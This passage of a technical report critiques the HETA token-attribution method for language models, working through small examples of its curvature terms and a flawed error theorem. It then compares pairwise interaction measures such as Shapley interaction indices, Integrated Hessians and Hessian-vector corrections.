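A hypothetical model chooses between "Oslo" and "Bergen" from two context tokens, "capital" and "Norway". Each token's embedding is a single number, $x_1$ for "capital" and $x_2$ for "Norway". Both are 1 in the prompt, and removing a token sets its number to 0. The logit for "Oslo" exceeds the logit for "Bergen" by $x_1 + 2x_2 = 3$, which gives "Oslo" a probability of 0.953.

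Suppose the model has one attention head, which gives "capital" a weight of 0.6 and "Norway" a weight of 0.4. If the vectors it takes from them have sizes 1 and 6, the products are 0.6 and 2.4. Dividing each by their sum gives gates of 0.2 and 0.8.

The curvature is the second derivative of the log-probability with respect to the lead, $-p(1-p) = -0.045$, which is also the diagonal entry for "capital". The entry for "Norway" is four times as large, −0.181, because its number is multiplied by two in the lead. The other columns come from removing each token.

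| Token | Gate | Curvature | KL score | HETA score | Log-probability drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "capital" | 0.2 | 0.045 | 0.031 | 0.008 | 0.078 |
| "Norway" | 0.8 | 0.181 | 0.170 | 0.140 | 0.265 |

HETA correctly ranks "Norway" first but exaggerates the difference. The score for "Norway" is about 18 times that of "capital", while its log-probability drop is only 3.4 times as large. The HETA scores add up to 0.148, but removing both tokens lowers the log-probability by 0.645. The calculation does not use the off-diagonal entry of the Hessian, −0.090.

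### Cheaper versions and what they leave out

HETA has to remove each token separately and compute Hessian products for each one, so Pramanik and colleagues developed several approximations. By default, they combine the low-rank and windowed approximations.

The low-rank version keeps only the 64 strongest directions of curvature, which works well only if the curvature is concentrated in a few directions rather than spread evenly over many. An appendix bounds the resulting error, but the constant in the bound is too small. Bounding a sum of absolute values by the root-sum-of-squares norm requires multiplying the norm by the square root of the number of entries. The appendix defines $S_i$ over $d$ rows and $Td$ columns, where $d$ is the length of an embedding and $T$ is the number of tokens, so the factor should be $d\sqrt{T}$, but the paper uses $\sqrt{d}$. For 512 tokens with 4,096 numbers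 each, the correct factor is about 1,450 times larger, so the guarantee is far weaker than stated.

The windowed version splits a long prompt into 512-token windows that overlap by half, scores each window separately and averages the results. Pramanik and colleagues acknowledge that it can miss interactions between distant tokens. Their algorithm also makes the gates sum to one within each window. If the opening window supplies 1% of the attention flow, its tokens should share a total gate of 0.01, but they share a total of 1, as much as the tokens in the window that contains the answer.

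Pramanik and colleagues computed second derivatives only in the last six layers of their largest model, which has 70 billion parameters. By those layers, attention has mixed information from different tokens, so the vector at a token's position no longer represents that token alone. If the model combined two facts in an earlier layer, the late-layer curvature may not reflect that interaction.

HETA can optionally replace the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton approximation, which leaves out the network's own second derivatives. Apart from its sign, the remaining matrix is $J_i^\top F J_i$, the same one that gives the KL score for small changes. With this option, the curvature term therefore mostly repeats information already in the KL term.

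On GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, the full method took 1,280 seconds per 1,000 prompts of 2,048 tokens. The time fell to 850 seconds with a low-rank approximation, 760 with only the last six layers, 690 with windows, and 610 with both the low-rank approximation and windows.

The sources disagree about how much more computation HETA needs than other methods. The ICLR paper reports about 1.4 times as much as methods based on gradients or removal. *Can Linear Attributions Explain Nonlinear LLMs?*, a poster on the same method by Pramanik, Velasquez and colleagues, reports 455 seconds per 1,000 prompts for the full version and 2 to 10 seconds for the alternatives, so the full version takes roughly 45 to 230 times as long.

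Even 455 seconds looks too fast for the stated prompt length of 512 tokens. A forward pass takes about two operations per parameter for each token. Removing 512 tokens one at a time from 1,000 prompts therefore takes about $1.6 \times 10^{18}$ operations on GPT-J, even if the software reuses everything before the removed token. The A100 processor used in these experiments can perform at most about $3.1 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second, so the KL term alone should take more than 80 minutes. The most likely explanation is that 512 was an upper limit and most prompts were much shorter. That would also explain why the paper reports the same 455 seconds for a length of 1,024.

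### The argument for combining three measures

Pramanik and colleagues argue that each part corrects a weakness of the others. They report that the gate alone gives too much weight to frequent tokens with little effect, and that curvature alone picks out tokens that are sensitive but irrelevant to the answer. The KL score is biased towards rare tokens. In the combined score, a token ranks high only if the attention flow from it is large and at least one of the other measures is too. This is a reasonable way to filter out noise when the aim is a ranking.

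The argument for using curvature is that a gradient can be close to zero even when a larger change would matter. The Hessian can miss such a change too, as the earlier example of $\ln(1 + e^z)$ showed. Curvature does help where the slope is zero but the function bends, such as at the top of a hill.

Pramanik and colleagues support the curvature term by comparing the full method with versions that use only the gate or only the KL score. Those versions each lack two parts, so they don't isolate its effect, but another test removes only the curvature term. In that test, the researchers transplant internal activations from a prompt with the evidence into a distracting prompt, and count how often at least one of the five top-ranked tokens belongs to the evidence. Without curvature, the rate falls from 86% to 77%. This suggests that curvature improves the ranking, but not that it does so by detecting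 interactions between tokens.

### Two definitions of curvature

The paper defines $S_i$ in two incompatible ways. Equation 3 and Algorithm 1 use only token $i$'s diagonal block, $H_{ii}$, as in the steps above. An appendix sums the absolute values in all of the Hessian's rows for token $i$, including the off-diagonal blocks with every other token.

The difference decides whether HETA can detect interactions at all. For $g = x_1 x_2$, the Hessian is

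$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The function consists entirely of an interaction, but both diagonal entries of its Hessian are zero, so the own-block curvature is zero. The whole-row curvature is 1 for each input.

Pramanik and colleagues present the Hessian term as a way to capture "nonlinear and interaction effects". Under either definition, it captures interactions between the numbers inside one token's embedding, but only the whole-row definition covers interactions between tokens. In discussing the theory, however, they write that $S_i$ recovers "diagonal curvature mass", which fits the own-block definition.

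The mismatch is older than the ICLR paper. An anonymous draft, also called *Can Linear Attributions Explain Nonlinear LLMs?*, contains both definitions. A workshop paper of the same title by Pramanik, Maliha and colleagues, which calls the method HEAT, uses the own-block formula in its main text. All three versions give that formula as the method, so it probably produced the published results. The code repository linked in the ICLR paper would show which formula was used.

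Using the whole row would be an improvement, but it would still leave out two things that one needs to know about an interaction:

- **Its sign.** The functions $x_1 x_2$ and $x_1 + x_2 - x_1 x_2$ describe a conjunction and a redundancy. Their off-diagonal entries are +1 and −1, and taking absolute values makes them the same.
- **The partner.** In $x_1 x_2 + x_3 x_4$, the first input interacts with the second, and in $x_1 x_3 + x_2 x_4$ it interacts with the third. With all inputs at 1, every input has a whole-row curvature of 1 in both functions.

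The algorithm already computes some of the missing information. The product $Hr$ for token $i$ has a part for every other token $j$, equal to $H_{ji}\,r$. If that part is large, tokens $i$ and $j$ interact. Step 3 keeps only the part for token $i$ and discards the rest.

### Redundancy, conjunction and parity under HETA

The earlier examples of redundancy, conjunction and parity show how much each definition can detect. Let $a$ and $b$ be the fractions of the two sentences removed, and suppose that the probability of the top word changes as follows:

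- ticket and hotel booking: $0.9 - 0.8ab$
- two keys: $0.1 + 0.8(1-a)(1-b)$
- two switch presses: $0.9 - 0.8(a + b - 2ab)$

These formulas match the earlier examples when each sentence is either fully present or fully absent. The table gives the curvature with respect to $a$ and $b$ at the full prompt, calculated for this report.

| Case | KL score of each sentence | Own-block curvature | Whole-row curvature | Interaction in log-probability |
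|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | 0 | 0 | 0.889 | +2.197 |
| Conjunction | 1.758 | 0.790 | 0.889 | −2.197 |
| Parity | 1.758 | 0.790 | 1.778 | −4.394 |

With the own-block definition, both Oslo sentences get a HETA score of zero, whatever the gates and weights. The model may attend strongly to both sentences, which would make their gates large, but HETA multiplies the gate by the other two terms, and both are zero here.

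The keys and the switch presses get the same HETA scores if their gates are equal, although removing both sentences destroys one prediction and restores the other. The own-block formula makes this unavoidable because the KL score and the diagonal block both describe the effect of changing one token while the rest of the prompt stays fixed, and that effect is the same in both cases.

The whole-row definition detects the redundancy, but it gives the redundant and the conjunctive sentences the same curvature, 0.889, even though their interactions have opposite signs. It can also miss redundancy altogether, as in the earlier variant of Mira's case, where the Hessian is zero at the full prompt.

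In a real model, the curvature of a repeated sentence is unlikely to be exactly zero, because an embedding has thousands of directions and HETA tests random ones. The two Oslo sentences might then get positive scores, and large gates could raise them in the ranking. That would be useful, but it would depend on how random changes to the embeddings affect the model's output, rather than on how losing the destination affects it.

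### The claim that HETA reduces the error

Theorem A2.2 in the ICLR paper is meant to show that HETA predicts the effect of a joint removal better than gradients or KL scores do. The anonymous draft refers to such a theorem but doesn't contain it. For a set $R$ of removed tokens, the theorem gives this bound:

$$\Big| g(X) - g(X_{\setminus R}) - \sum_{i \in R} A_i \Big| \le \min\{E_{\text{grad}},\, E_{\text{KL}}\} - \beta c_1 \sum_{i \in R} \|\Delta x_i\|\, \|H_{ii}\| - \gamma c_3 \sum_{i \in R} \Delta_i^+ + C \|\Delta X\|^3.$$

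$E_{\text{grad}}$ and $E_{\text{KL}}$ are the error bounds for gradients and KL scores, respectively. $\Delta_i^+$ is a token's log-probability drop, with negative values set to zero. $c_1$, $c_3$ and $C$ are constants, and $c_1$ and $c_3$ are positive.

The theorem is false because its left side is an absolute value, which can't be negative, while its right side can be. In one case that satisfies all the assumptions, two tokens together give the target a probability of almost 1. Removing either one lowers the probability to 0.368, and removing both lowers it to 0.135. The log-probability falls by 1 for each token and by 2 for both, so there is no interaction. If the log-probability also changes linearly as the tokens are removed, the Hessian is zero.

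Because the prediction starts at a probability of 1, each KL score equals the log-probability drop. The KL scores therefore add up to 2, the correct total, and $E_{\text{KL}}$ is zero. The bound on HETA's error becomes $-2\gamma c_3$, a negative number. The HETA scores add up to $0.5\,(M_1 + M_2) = 0.5$, so their error is 1.5, which is larger than the KL scores' error even though the theorem implies it should be smaller.

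The problem extends beyond this example. $E_{\text{grad}}$ and $E_{\text{KL}}$ don't depend on the weights, so a large enough $\gamma$ makes the bound negative whenever any removed token supports the target. A large enough $\beta$ does the same whenever any removed token has a nonzero diagonal block. Pramanik and colleagues limit their claim of a strict improvement to small embedding changes and suitable weights, but small changes make the problem worse, because halving a small change reduces $E_{\text{grad}}$ to a quarter and the subtracted terms only to about half. The proof ends by choosing weights for which the subtracted terms dominate the error bounds, which are exactly the weights that make the bound negative.

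The proof wrongly treats the curvature and KL terms as corrections to subtract from an error. Adding a positive amount to the scores brings their sum closer to the true effect only if the sum was too low. In the two-key example, the log-probability drops add up to 4.394, but the joint drop is 2.197. The sum is already twice the joint drop, so any positive addition increases the error.

Diagonal curvature is also the wrong thing to add to a KL score, because the error in the sum of KL scores comes from the off-diagonal blocks and the calibration gap. An extra diagonal term might happen to offset some of that error, but it measures neither cause.

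The gate also prevents the KL scores from adding up across tokens. Because the gates sum to one, the sum of $M_i I_i$ over all tokens is a weighted average of the KL scores and can never exceed the largest of them. Suppose that 20 tokens each have a KL score of 0.1. The scores add up to 2, but their weighted average is 0.1, and multiplying by $\gamma = 0.5$ leaves 0.05. An appendix states that HETA scores approximately add up to the total log-probability drop when the off-diagonal blocks are negligible. The earlier example contradicts this too, since those blocks are zero but the scores add up to 0.5 and the total drop is 2.

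HETA can still produce good rankings. Multiplying every score by the same number leaves the order unchanged, so a sum that is too small doesn't matter for ranking. Experiments are needed to determine whether the rankings are good.

### What fitting the weights would achieve

A second result, Theorem A2.5, is correct but more modest. Instead of fixing $\beta$ and $\gamma$ in advance, one removes many sets of tokens, records the log-probability drop for each, and chooses the nonnegative weights that minimize the average squared error:

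$$\min_{\beta,\, \gamma \,\ge\, 0}\; \mathbb{E}_R\left[\Big( g(X) - g(X_{\setminus R}) - \sum_{i \in R} M_i (\beta S_i + \gamma I_i) \Big)^2\right].$$

This is ordinary least squares with two unknowns, so a best pair of weights always exists. The pair is unique unless the gated curvature and KL terms are proportional. Pramanik and colleagues conclude that HETA is the best gated combination of curvature and KL for predicting the effects of removals. That holds for the fitted weights and the chosen mix of removals. The conclusion doesn't show that a gated combination of these two terms is a good choice, and other scores can do better.

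It also doesn't apply to unfitted weights. The main experiments set both weights to 0.5. Pramanik and colleagues compared five pairs of weights and found that 0.5 and 0.5 gave the best overall results, but they only tested pairs that sum to one.

The example with "capital" and "Norway" shows how much this can matter. Removing "capital" lowers the log-probability by 0.078, removing "Norway" lowers it by 0.265, and removing both lowers it by 0.645. The table compares how well different scores predict these three effects, weighted equally (calculated for this report).

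| Scores | "capital" | "Norway" | Sum | Typical error (root mean square) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HETA, both weights 0.5 | 0.008 | 0.140 | 0.148 | 0.298 |
| KL scores | 0.031 | 0.170 | 0.201 | 0.263 |
| Log-probability drops | 0.078 | 0.265 | 0.343 | 0.174 |
| HETA, fitted weights | 0.028 | 0.447 | 0.475 | 0.147 |
| Best possible pair of scores | 0.179 | 0.365 | 0.544 | 0.101 |

With fixed weights, HETA is less accurate than the plain KL scores. Fitting the weights roughly halves its error and makes it slightly more accurate than the log-probability drops. The fitted weights are $\beta = 3.10$ and $\gamma = 0$, so the best version of HETA here does not use the KL term. If the weights had to sum to one, the two scores could add up to at most 0.154, less than a quarter of the joint effect. The exact numbers depend on the invented gates and embeddings, but fitted weights can be far from 0.5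 and 0.5.

The last row shows the best fit possible for any method that gives each token one score and adds the scores. Matching the two single removals requires scores of 0.078 and 0.265, which add up to 0.343, but matching the joint removal requires a total of 0.645. The difference, 0.302, is the interaction. Least squares spreads it evenly over the three predictions, leaving an error of 0.101 in each. Eliminating this error requires a separate number for the pair.

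## Measuring the interaction of two tokens directly

The direct way to give a pair of tokens its own score is to run the model with both tokens present, with each one missing, and with both missing. Let $v(S)$ be the quantity of interest when only the tokens in $S$ are present. For tokens $i$ and $j$ and a set $T$ of other tokens, the second difference is

$$\delta_{ij}v(T) = v(T \cup \{i,j\}) - v(T \cup \{i\}) - v(T \cup \{j\}) + v(T).$$

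To measure a pair in its original prompt, $T$ is everything else in the prompt.

### Four runs of the model

One can set $v$ to minus the KL divergence from the full-context prediction, so the full prompt has a value of 0 and any change in the prediction makes the value negative. The earlier examples then give these results.

| Case | Both present | First only | Second only | Neither | Second difference | Interaction |
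|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundancy (ticket, hotel) | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.758 | −1.758 | +1.758 |
| Conjunction (two keys) | 0 | −1.758 | −1.758 | −1.758 | +1.758 | −1.758 |
| Parity (two presses) | 0 | −1.758 | −1.758 | 0 | +3.516 | −3.516 |

The values in the last two columns are always equal in size and opposite in sign. Interaction, as defined earlier, is positive when removing two tokens together has a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects, as with redundant tokens. The second difference comes from game theory, where players join a team, and is positive when two players add more together than they do separately, as with the two keys. Shapley interaction scores follow the game-theory convention, so a positive score means conjunction and a negative one means redundancy.

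A second difference is exact for removals of any size and needs no gradients, but scoring every pair of tokens takes a separate run for each pair. A prompt of $n$ tokens has $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, or 130,816 for 512 tokens. Adding the full prompt and the 512 single removals brings the total to 131,329 runs, about 256 times as many as the single-removal scores need. Scoring every pair of sentences is feasible for the 144-sentence chains of reasoning that Bogdan and colleagues studied, since it would take 10,296 joint removals per chain.

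Even a complete table of pairs can miss redundancy. Suppose Mira's prompt also says "Her museum pass is for Oslo". Removing any two of the three Oslo sentences leaves the third, so every individual score and every pairwise interaction is zero. The effect appears only when all three are missing, and 512 tokens have 22,238,720 triples. Another approach is to measure pairs while varying which other tokens are present. Without the museum pass, the second difference for the ticket and the hotel booking is again −1.758.

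### What Shapley values leave out

Shapley values vary the other tokens in this way, but they score one token at a time. The two original Oslo sentences get 0.879 each, because whichever is added first contributes 1.758 nats and the other contributes nothing. The two keys also get 0.879 each, because the first one added contributes nothing and the second contributes 1.758. Redundancy and conjunction therefore get the same scores. With the two switch presses, adding the first takes away 1.758 and adding the second restores it, so each press gets zero, as an irrelevant token would.

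Single-removal scores confuse different cases, so the two kinds of score are more informative together.

| Case | Single-removal score | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | 0 | 0 |
| Redundancy | 0 | 0.879 |
| Conjunction | 1.758 | 0.879 |
| Parity | 1.758 | 0 |

When only two tokens matter, the difference between a token's Shapley value and its single-removal score is half the interaction. With more tokens, a nonzero difference still shows that the token interacts with at least one other token, but not which.

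### Three ways to average over the rest of the prompt

Interaction indices score each pair of tokens by averaging its second difference over different sets $T$. They differ in how they weight those sets and how they treat single-token scores.

The Shapley interaction index treats the pair as one player, puts all the players in a random order, and takes the second difference at the set of tokens that come before the pair:

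$$I_{ij} = \sum_{T} \frac{t!\,(n-t-2)!}{(n-1)!}\; \delta_{ij}v(T),$$

where $t$ is the number of tokens in $T$. The single-token scores remain the ordinary Shapley values. Those already add up to the total effect, so adding the pair scores generally overshoots or undershoots it.

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, wanted the single and pair scores together to add up to the total, a property called efficiency. Their index orders all the tokens separately and takes the second difference at the set that comes before both members of the pair:

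$$I_{ij} = \frac{2}{n}\sum_{T} \frac{\delta_{ij}v(T)}{\binom{n-1}{t}}, \qquad I_i = v(\{i\}) - v(\varnothing).$$

A token's own score is the effect of adding it to an empty prompt. The pair scores include all other effects, even those that need three or more tokens.

Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, start from prediction instead. They choose single and pair scores whose sums match the model's behaviour on every subset as closely as possible, by minimizing

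$$\sum_{S} \mu(S)\Big(v(S) - v(\varnothing) - \sum_{i \in S} I_i - \sum_{\{i,j\} \subseteq S} I_{ij}\Big)^2, \qquad \mu(S) \propto \frac{1}{\binom{n}{s}\, s\,(n-s)},$$

where $s$ is the size of $S$. The scores must match the full prompt exactly, so Faith-Shap is also efficient. The weights favour subsets that are nearly full or nearly empty.

All three indices give interchangeable tokens the same scores and give zero to a token that never changes anything. When only two tokens matter, all three also give the same pair score, the second difference, but their scores differ for the three Oslo sentences.

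| Index | Each sentence | Each pair | Sum of all scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index | 0.586 | −0.879 | −0.879 |
| Shapley–Taylor | 1.758 | −1.172 | 1.758 |
| Faith-Shap | 1.465 | −0.879 | 1.758 |

All the pair scores are negative, so each index detects the redundancy that removals from the full prompt miss. But none of them describes it exactly, which would require a separate score for the triple. Removing one of the three sentences has no effect, but the Shapley–Taylor scores predict that it would improve the value by 0.586, and the Faith-Shap scores predict 0.293.

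Dhamdhere and colleagues argue against the older Shapley interaction index mainly because it lacks efficiency. For the product of $n$ inputs, each either present (1) or absent (0), the total effect is 1, but the index's pair scores add up to $n/2$. They also consider a majority function, which is 1 if at least half of the inputs are present. The index gives every pair a score of zero, which they find unexpected for a function that seems to be all interaction.

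The index gives each pair zero because it averages two opposite second differences. Any two of the three inputs are enough, so the other two form a conjunction when the third is absent (+1) and are redundant when it is present (−1). Faith-Shap also gives each pair zero and gives each input $1/3$, while Shapley–Taylor gives each input zero and each pair $1/3$. Both sets of scores add up to 1, so efficiency alone doesn't determine how much of an effect to attribute to interaction.

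Tsai and colleagues object that the Shapley–Taylor single scores depend entirely on an empty starting point. In their example, 11 people work on a task that needs at least two of them. Each person contributes 1 unit, and each pair loses 0.1 through friction. One person alone achieves nothing, so Shapley–Taylor gives each person 0 and then has to give each pair +0.1, as if they worked better together. Faith-Shap gives each person 0.95 and each pair −0.091. The objection is especially strong for language models, because a single word in an otherwise empty prompt is unlike almost anything a user would write.

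### Interaction scores for real text

Computing these indices exactly takes up to $2^n$ runs. Tsai and colleagues tested estimates on 50 movie reviews of 15 words each, short enough to run all 32,768 subsets and compare the estimates with exact values. The model was BERT, an encoder that classified the reviews as positive or negative. Reaching a given accuracy took about 890 runs for Faith-Shap, 2,780 for Shapley–Taylor and 3,960 for the Shapley interaction index. The team estimated Faith-Shap by regression and the others by sampling random orders, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the index from that of the estimation method. For 512 tokens, the regression would have to estimate 130,816 pair scores, which is practical only if most of them are close to zero.

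The pairs with large scores are often easy to recognize. In "I have never forgot this movie", Tsai and colleagues found an interaction of +0.818 between "never" and "forgot". Each word pushes the prediction towards negative when scored alone. In a review calling a film poor, the interaction between "only" and "good" was −0.375.

A third pair, "appalling" and "waste", had an interaction of +0.357 in a review that the model classified as negative. A positive Shapley interaction normally means conjunction, but here each word probably lowers the probability of a positive review, and either one alone causes most of the drop. Two redundant tokens that lower the output have a positive second difference, so the signs in the table of second differences hold for log-probability only when both tokens support the target. KL scores count any change as positive, so their second difference has the same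 sign for redundant tokens whether the tokens raise or lower the target's probability.

To save computation, Dhamdhere and colleagues selected a few influential words with a gradient-based method, then computed interactions only among those. The selection method matters because selecting sentences by their single-removal scores would drop both of Mira's Oslo sentences before anyone tested them as a pair.

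### All the local cross-terms from n products

Derivatives offer a cheaper way to scan every pair. The expansion given earlier approximates the interaction of two tokens by $-\Delta x_i^\top H_{ij}\,\Delta x_j$. To compute this for one token $j$ and every possible partner:

1. Build a vector that contains $\Delta x_j$ in token $j$'s position and zeros in all the others.
2. Multiply the Hessian by this vector. The result has a part for every token $i$, equal to $H_{ij}\,\Delta x_j$.
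3. Take the dot product of each part with $\Delta x_i$.

Repeating this for each token gives the whole matrix of pairs after $n$ products. HETA already computes products of this kind, but it uses random directions and keeps only each token's own block. The matrix is symmetric, so the two entries for each pair should match, which provides a check on the calculation.

Zhang and Wang estimate that one Hessian-vector product takes about as long as three backward passes, and they measured a ratio of 2.8 on a model with 410 million parameters. If a backward pass takes about twice as long as a forward pass, 512 products take as long as roughly 3,000 forward passes, about one-fortieth of the time needed to remove every pair of tokens.

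But the result is local and can have the wrong sign. The earlier formulas for partial removal described how the probability of the top word changes as two sentences are gradually removed. Suppose the target's lead (the difference between the two logits) follows the same patterns instead, moving between +2.197 and −2.197. Complete removals then have exactly the same effects as before, but the local estimates are very different. The last column shows an alternative that takes less compute, explained below. All values are on the log-probability scale.

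| Case | What follows the pattern | True interaction | Hessian estimate | Change in gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | probability | +2.197 | +0.889 | +0.889 |
| Conjunction | probability | −2.197 | −0.099 | −0.889 |
| Parity | probability | −4.394 | −0.988 | −8.889 |
| Redundancy | lead | +2.197 | +0.439 | +0.439 |
| Conjunction | lead | −2.197 | +1.299 | −0.439 |
| Parity | lead | −4.394 | +0.859 | −4.394 |

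In the first three rows, the Hessian has the correct sign in every row, so it separates redundancy from conjunction, which the absolute values in HETA cannot do. But it makes the conjunction look nine times weaker than the redundancy, although they are equally strong. In the last three rows, the conjunction looks more redundant than the actual redundancy. This happens because, at a probability of 0.9, the softmax's curvature makes any two tokens that both raise the lead look redundant, and here that effect is larger than the network's conjunction.

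One remedy is to differentiate the lead instead of the log-probability. In the last three rows, this gives +4.394, −4.394 and −8.789, which are the exact interactions on the lead's scale. They are exact because the formulas are simple, but differentiating the lead also helps in real models because it removes the curvature of the final softmax from the calculation.

Another remedy is to remove one of the tokens completely. One computes the gradient for every token in the full prompt, removes token $j$, and computes the gradients again. If the estimated importance of token $i$ rises when $j$ is gone, the two look redundant, and if it falls, they look conjunctive. In symbols, the estimated interaction is

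$$\nabla_i g(X_{\setminus j})^\top \Delta x_i - \nabla_i g(X)^\top \Delta x_i.$$

This needs $n + 1$ gradient computations and no Hessian. *Explaining Explanations* (Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee, 2020) describes an existing method for genetic sequences that similarly changes one input and measures how the attribution of another changes. In the table, the estimate from removing a token has the correct sign in all six rows, although its size can be far off. The result can depend on which of the two tokens one removes, and a large difference between the two results suggests that neither is reliable.

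Both shortcuts still fail when the network doesn't respond to a small change in token $i$, as with the three Oslo sentences. If the probability of "Oslo" is $0.9 - 0.8abc$, where $a$, $b$ and $c$ are the fractions of the three sentences removed, every pairwise second derivative at the full prompt is zero, and removing any one sentence entirely doesn't change the gradient.

### Integrated Hessians

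Janizek and colleagues deal with flat regions by collecting second derivatives along a path instead of at one point. Their method, Integrated Hessians, builds on Integrated Gradients, which scores an input by averaging its gradient on the straight line from a baseline $x'$ to the actual input $x$, then multiplying by the distance $x_i - x_i'$. The resulting score is itself a function of the inputs, so one can apply Integrated Gradients to it again and ask how much input $j$ contributed to the score of input $i$. For two different inputs, this gives

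$$\Gamma_{ij} = (x_i - x_i')(x_j - x_j') \int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \alpha\beta\, \frac{\partial^2 f\big(x' + \alpha\beta(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i\, \partial x_j}\, d\alpha\, d\beta.$$

For $g = x_1 x_2$, with a baseline of $(0,0)$ and an input of $(1,1)$, the calculation is short. The mixed derivative is 1 everywhere, so

$$\Gamma_{12} = \Gamma_{21} = \int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \alpha\beta\, d\alpha\, d\beta = \frac{1}{4}.$$

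Integrated Gradients gives each input a score of $\int_0^1 \alpha\, d\alpha = \tfrac{1}{2}$. A token's own term is its score minus its interactions, so $\Gamma_{11} = \Gamma_{22} = \tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{1}{4} = \tfrac{1}{4}$, and the output of 1 splits into four equal terms.

The redundant function $x_1 + x_2 - x_1x_2$ has the same Integrated Gradients scores, one half each, but its own terms are $\tfrac{3}{4}$ and its cross-terms are $-\tfrac{1}{4}$. The sign of the cross-terms separates the two cases, but their size is harder to interpret. The second difference of $x_1x_2$ is 1, because the output is 0 unless both inputs are present, but the two cross-terms add up to only one half. Integrated Hessians assigns the rest to the inputs individually, because its terms must sum to the change in output and stay consistent with Integrated Gradients.

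The advantage of Integrated Hessians over a single Hessian is clearest in the exclusive-or network that Janizek and colleagues tested. The network's output is flat around all four combinations of its two binary inputs, so the Hessian is zero at each. Integrated Gradients gives the inputs the same scores at $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$. Integrated Hessians gives a negative interaction at $(1,1)$, where either input alone would raise the output but the two together cancel out.

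In simulations with ten inputs and 20 known pairwise interactions, the method found the largest interactions faster than four other methods in most settings, although a sampled version of the Shapley interaction index came close and took far more computation. In DistilBERT, a small encoder trained to classify movie reviews, the method found a positive interaction between "painfully" and "funny" in "painfully funny", even though "painfully" had a negative score on its own. It also found that several negative adjectives describing the same film interact positively, which is the same kind of redundancy as in "appalling waste".

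The path is a weakness for next-token prediction. Substituting $t = \alpha\beta$ turns the double integral into a single one that weights the mixed derivative at a fraction $t$ of the way from the baseline to the full prompt by $t\ln(1/t)$. This weight is highest at $t \approx 0.37$ and zero at the full prompt. Most of the score therefore comes from inputs in which every embedding is well below its normal size, such as the intermediate points where Liu and colleagues found large gradients on words like "and". The path also scales all the embeddings together, so it never includes a prompt in which one Oslo sentence is missing and the rest are intact.

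For one chosen pair, integrating has little point, because the four runs of a second difference give the exact interaction directly.

### Corrections tested inside language models

The most direct evidence on whether Hessian-vector products work at the scale of language models comes from Zhang and Wang. To the gradient estimate for an internal component, known as attribution patching, they add the second-order term:

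$$\hat\Delta_{\text{corrected}} = \nabla_a M^\top \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H\,\delta,$$

where $M$ is the log-probability of the correct token, $a$ is the component's output and $\delta$ is the change. The product uses the actual change as its direction, as a token version should use $\Delta x_j$.

Where the correction worked, it sometimes reduced the errors sharply. For Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters, on a task of choosing between two names, the average error fell from 19.8% with the gradient to 8.4% with one correction and 3.5% with the change split into five steps. For Gemma 2 with two billion parameters, on a task about comparing years, the error fell from 7.4% to 0.6%. In GPT-2, one attention head that responds to repeated tokens ranked 7th by true effect but 27th by gradient, and the correction moved it to 12th.

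Integrated Hessians did worse than the five-step correction on all nine tasks where Zhang and Wang compared them, by 1.5 to 13.9 percentage points. Zhang and Wang attribute this to the method's coefficient of $\tfrac{1}{4}$, where a Taylor expansion has $\tfrac{1}{2}$, and note that Integrated Hessians was designed to divide up credit, not to correct errors. They also estimate that Integrated Gradients, applied to each head separately, would take about 25 days per task on one processor for the largest models, while a single correction took 2.4 to 28.7 hours.

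They also treat the gradient estimate as unreliable when the second-order term is large compared with it. On the 410-million-parameter model, a cutoff of 0.3 for this ratio caught 89% of the components whose error exceeded half of the true effect, but only 36% of the components it flagged had such errors. On GPT-2, correcting only the components flagged by a lower cutoff of 0.1 achieved 97% of the improvement from correcting every component, with 28% of the computation.

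All of these corrections concern one component at a time, so they correspond to the diagonal blocks. Zhang and Wang name the off-diagonal terms that appear when several components change together, but they don't measure them, and they estimate that doing so would take about $n^2$ products. In fact $n$ products are enough, because each product returns a whole column of the matrix if we differentiate with respect to changes in all the components at once.

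The results show that exact products are practical to compute in models with billions of parameters, and that following the actual change matters. There is reason to expect more difficulty with token embeddings. In GPT-2, Zhang and Wang found that the Hessian varied much more sharply in the first layer, at a typical rate of 0.065, than in the middle layers (0.001 to 0.002) or the last (0.0001). Their error bound failed mainly in the first layer, the one closest to the embeddings. Gemma 2 didn't show the same steady decline, so the problem may depend on the architecture.

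### Using the Hessian only to find groups

*H-Sets* (Mehrotra, Clifford and colleagues, CVPR 2026) does use the off-diagonal entries of the Hessian, but for images. The method starts from an influential pixel and computes its second derivatives with every other pixel. It adds the pixels whose entries exceed a threshold, then repeats the search from those pixels until the group reaches a maximum size, which was 2,000 or 3,000 pixels in the main tests, depending on the image collection. A segmentation program keeps the groups within plausible objects. The method scores each group with gradients along a path rather than with the Hessian, because second derivatives can vanish where the model's output is flat.

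*H-Sets* tests its method on four convolutional networks and two image collections by replacing the highest-scoring pixels and measuring how far the model's performance falls. In the main comparison, H-Sets did best in all eight combinations of network and collection, though often by a small margin, such as 0.38 to 0.35. The supplement adds DeepLIFT, an older method that ignores interactions, which scored higher than H-Sets in two of the eight, including 0.43 to 0.34 with one network. H-Sets took 16 to 46 seconds per image, while Integrated Gradients took less than 0.3 seconds.

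These results are weak evidence that the Hessian finds the right partners. Changing the threshold from 0.1 to 0.8 left the faithfulness score between 0.37 and 0.41, and none of the ablations in the main text replaces the Hessian search with a simpler way of choosing pixels. The choice of starting pixel clearly matters, since choosing it at random lowered the score from 0.65 to 0.50 with one network.

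Separating the search for pairs from their measurement is still a good idea for text. Hessian products or changes in gradient could pick out promising pairs, and joint removals could then measure their interactions exactly. Once the single-removal results are available, checking the 100 strongest candidates would take only 100 joint removals. H-Sets keeps only entries above a positive threshold, but redundant tokens that support the target have negative entries, so a version for text should search by absolute value and keep the signs. It should also multiply the raw derivatives that H-Sets uses by $\Delta x_i$ and $\Delta x_j$, so that they describe the removal of a token.

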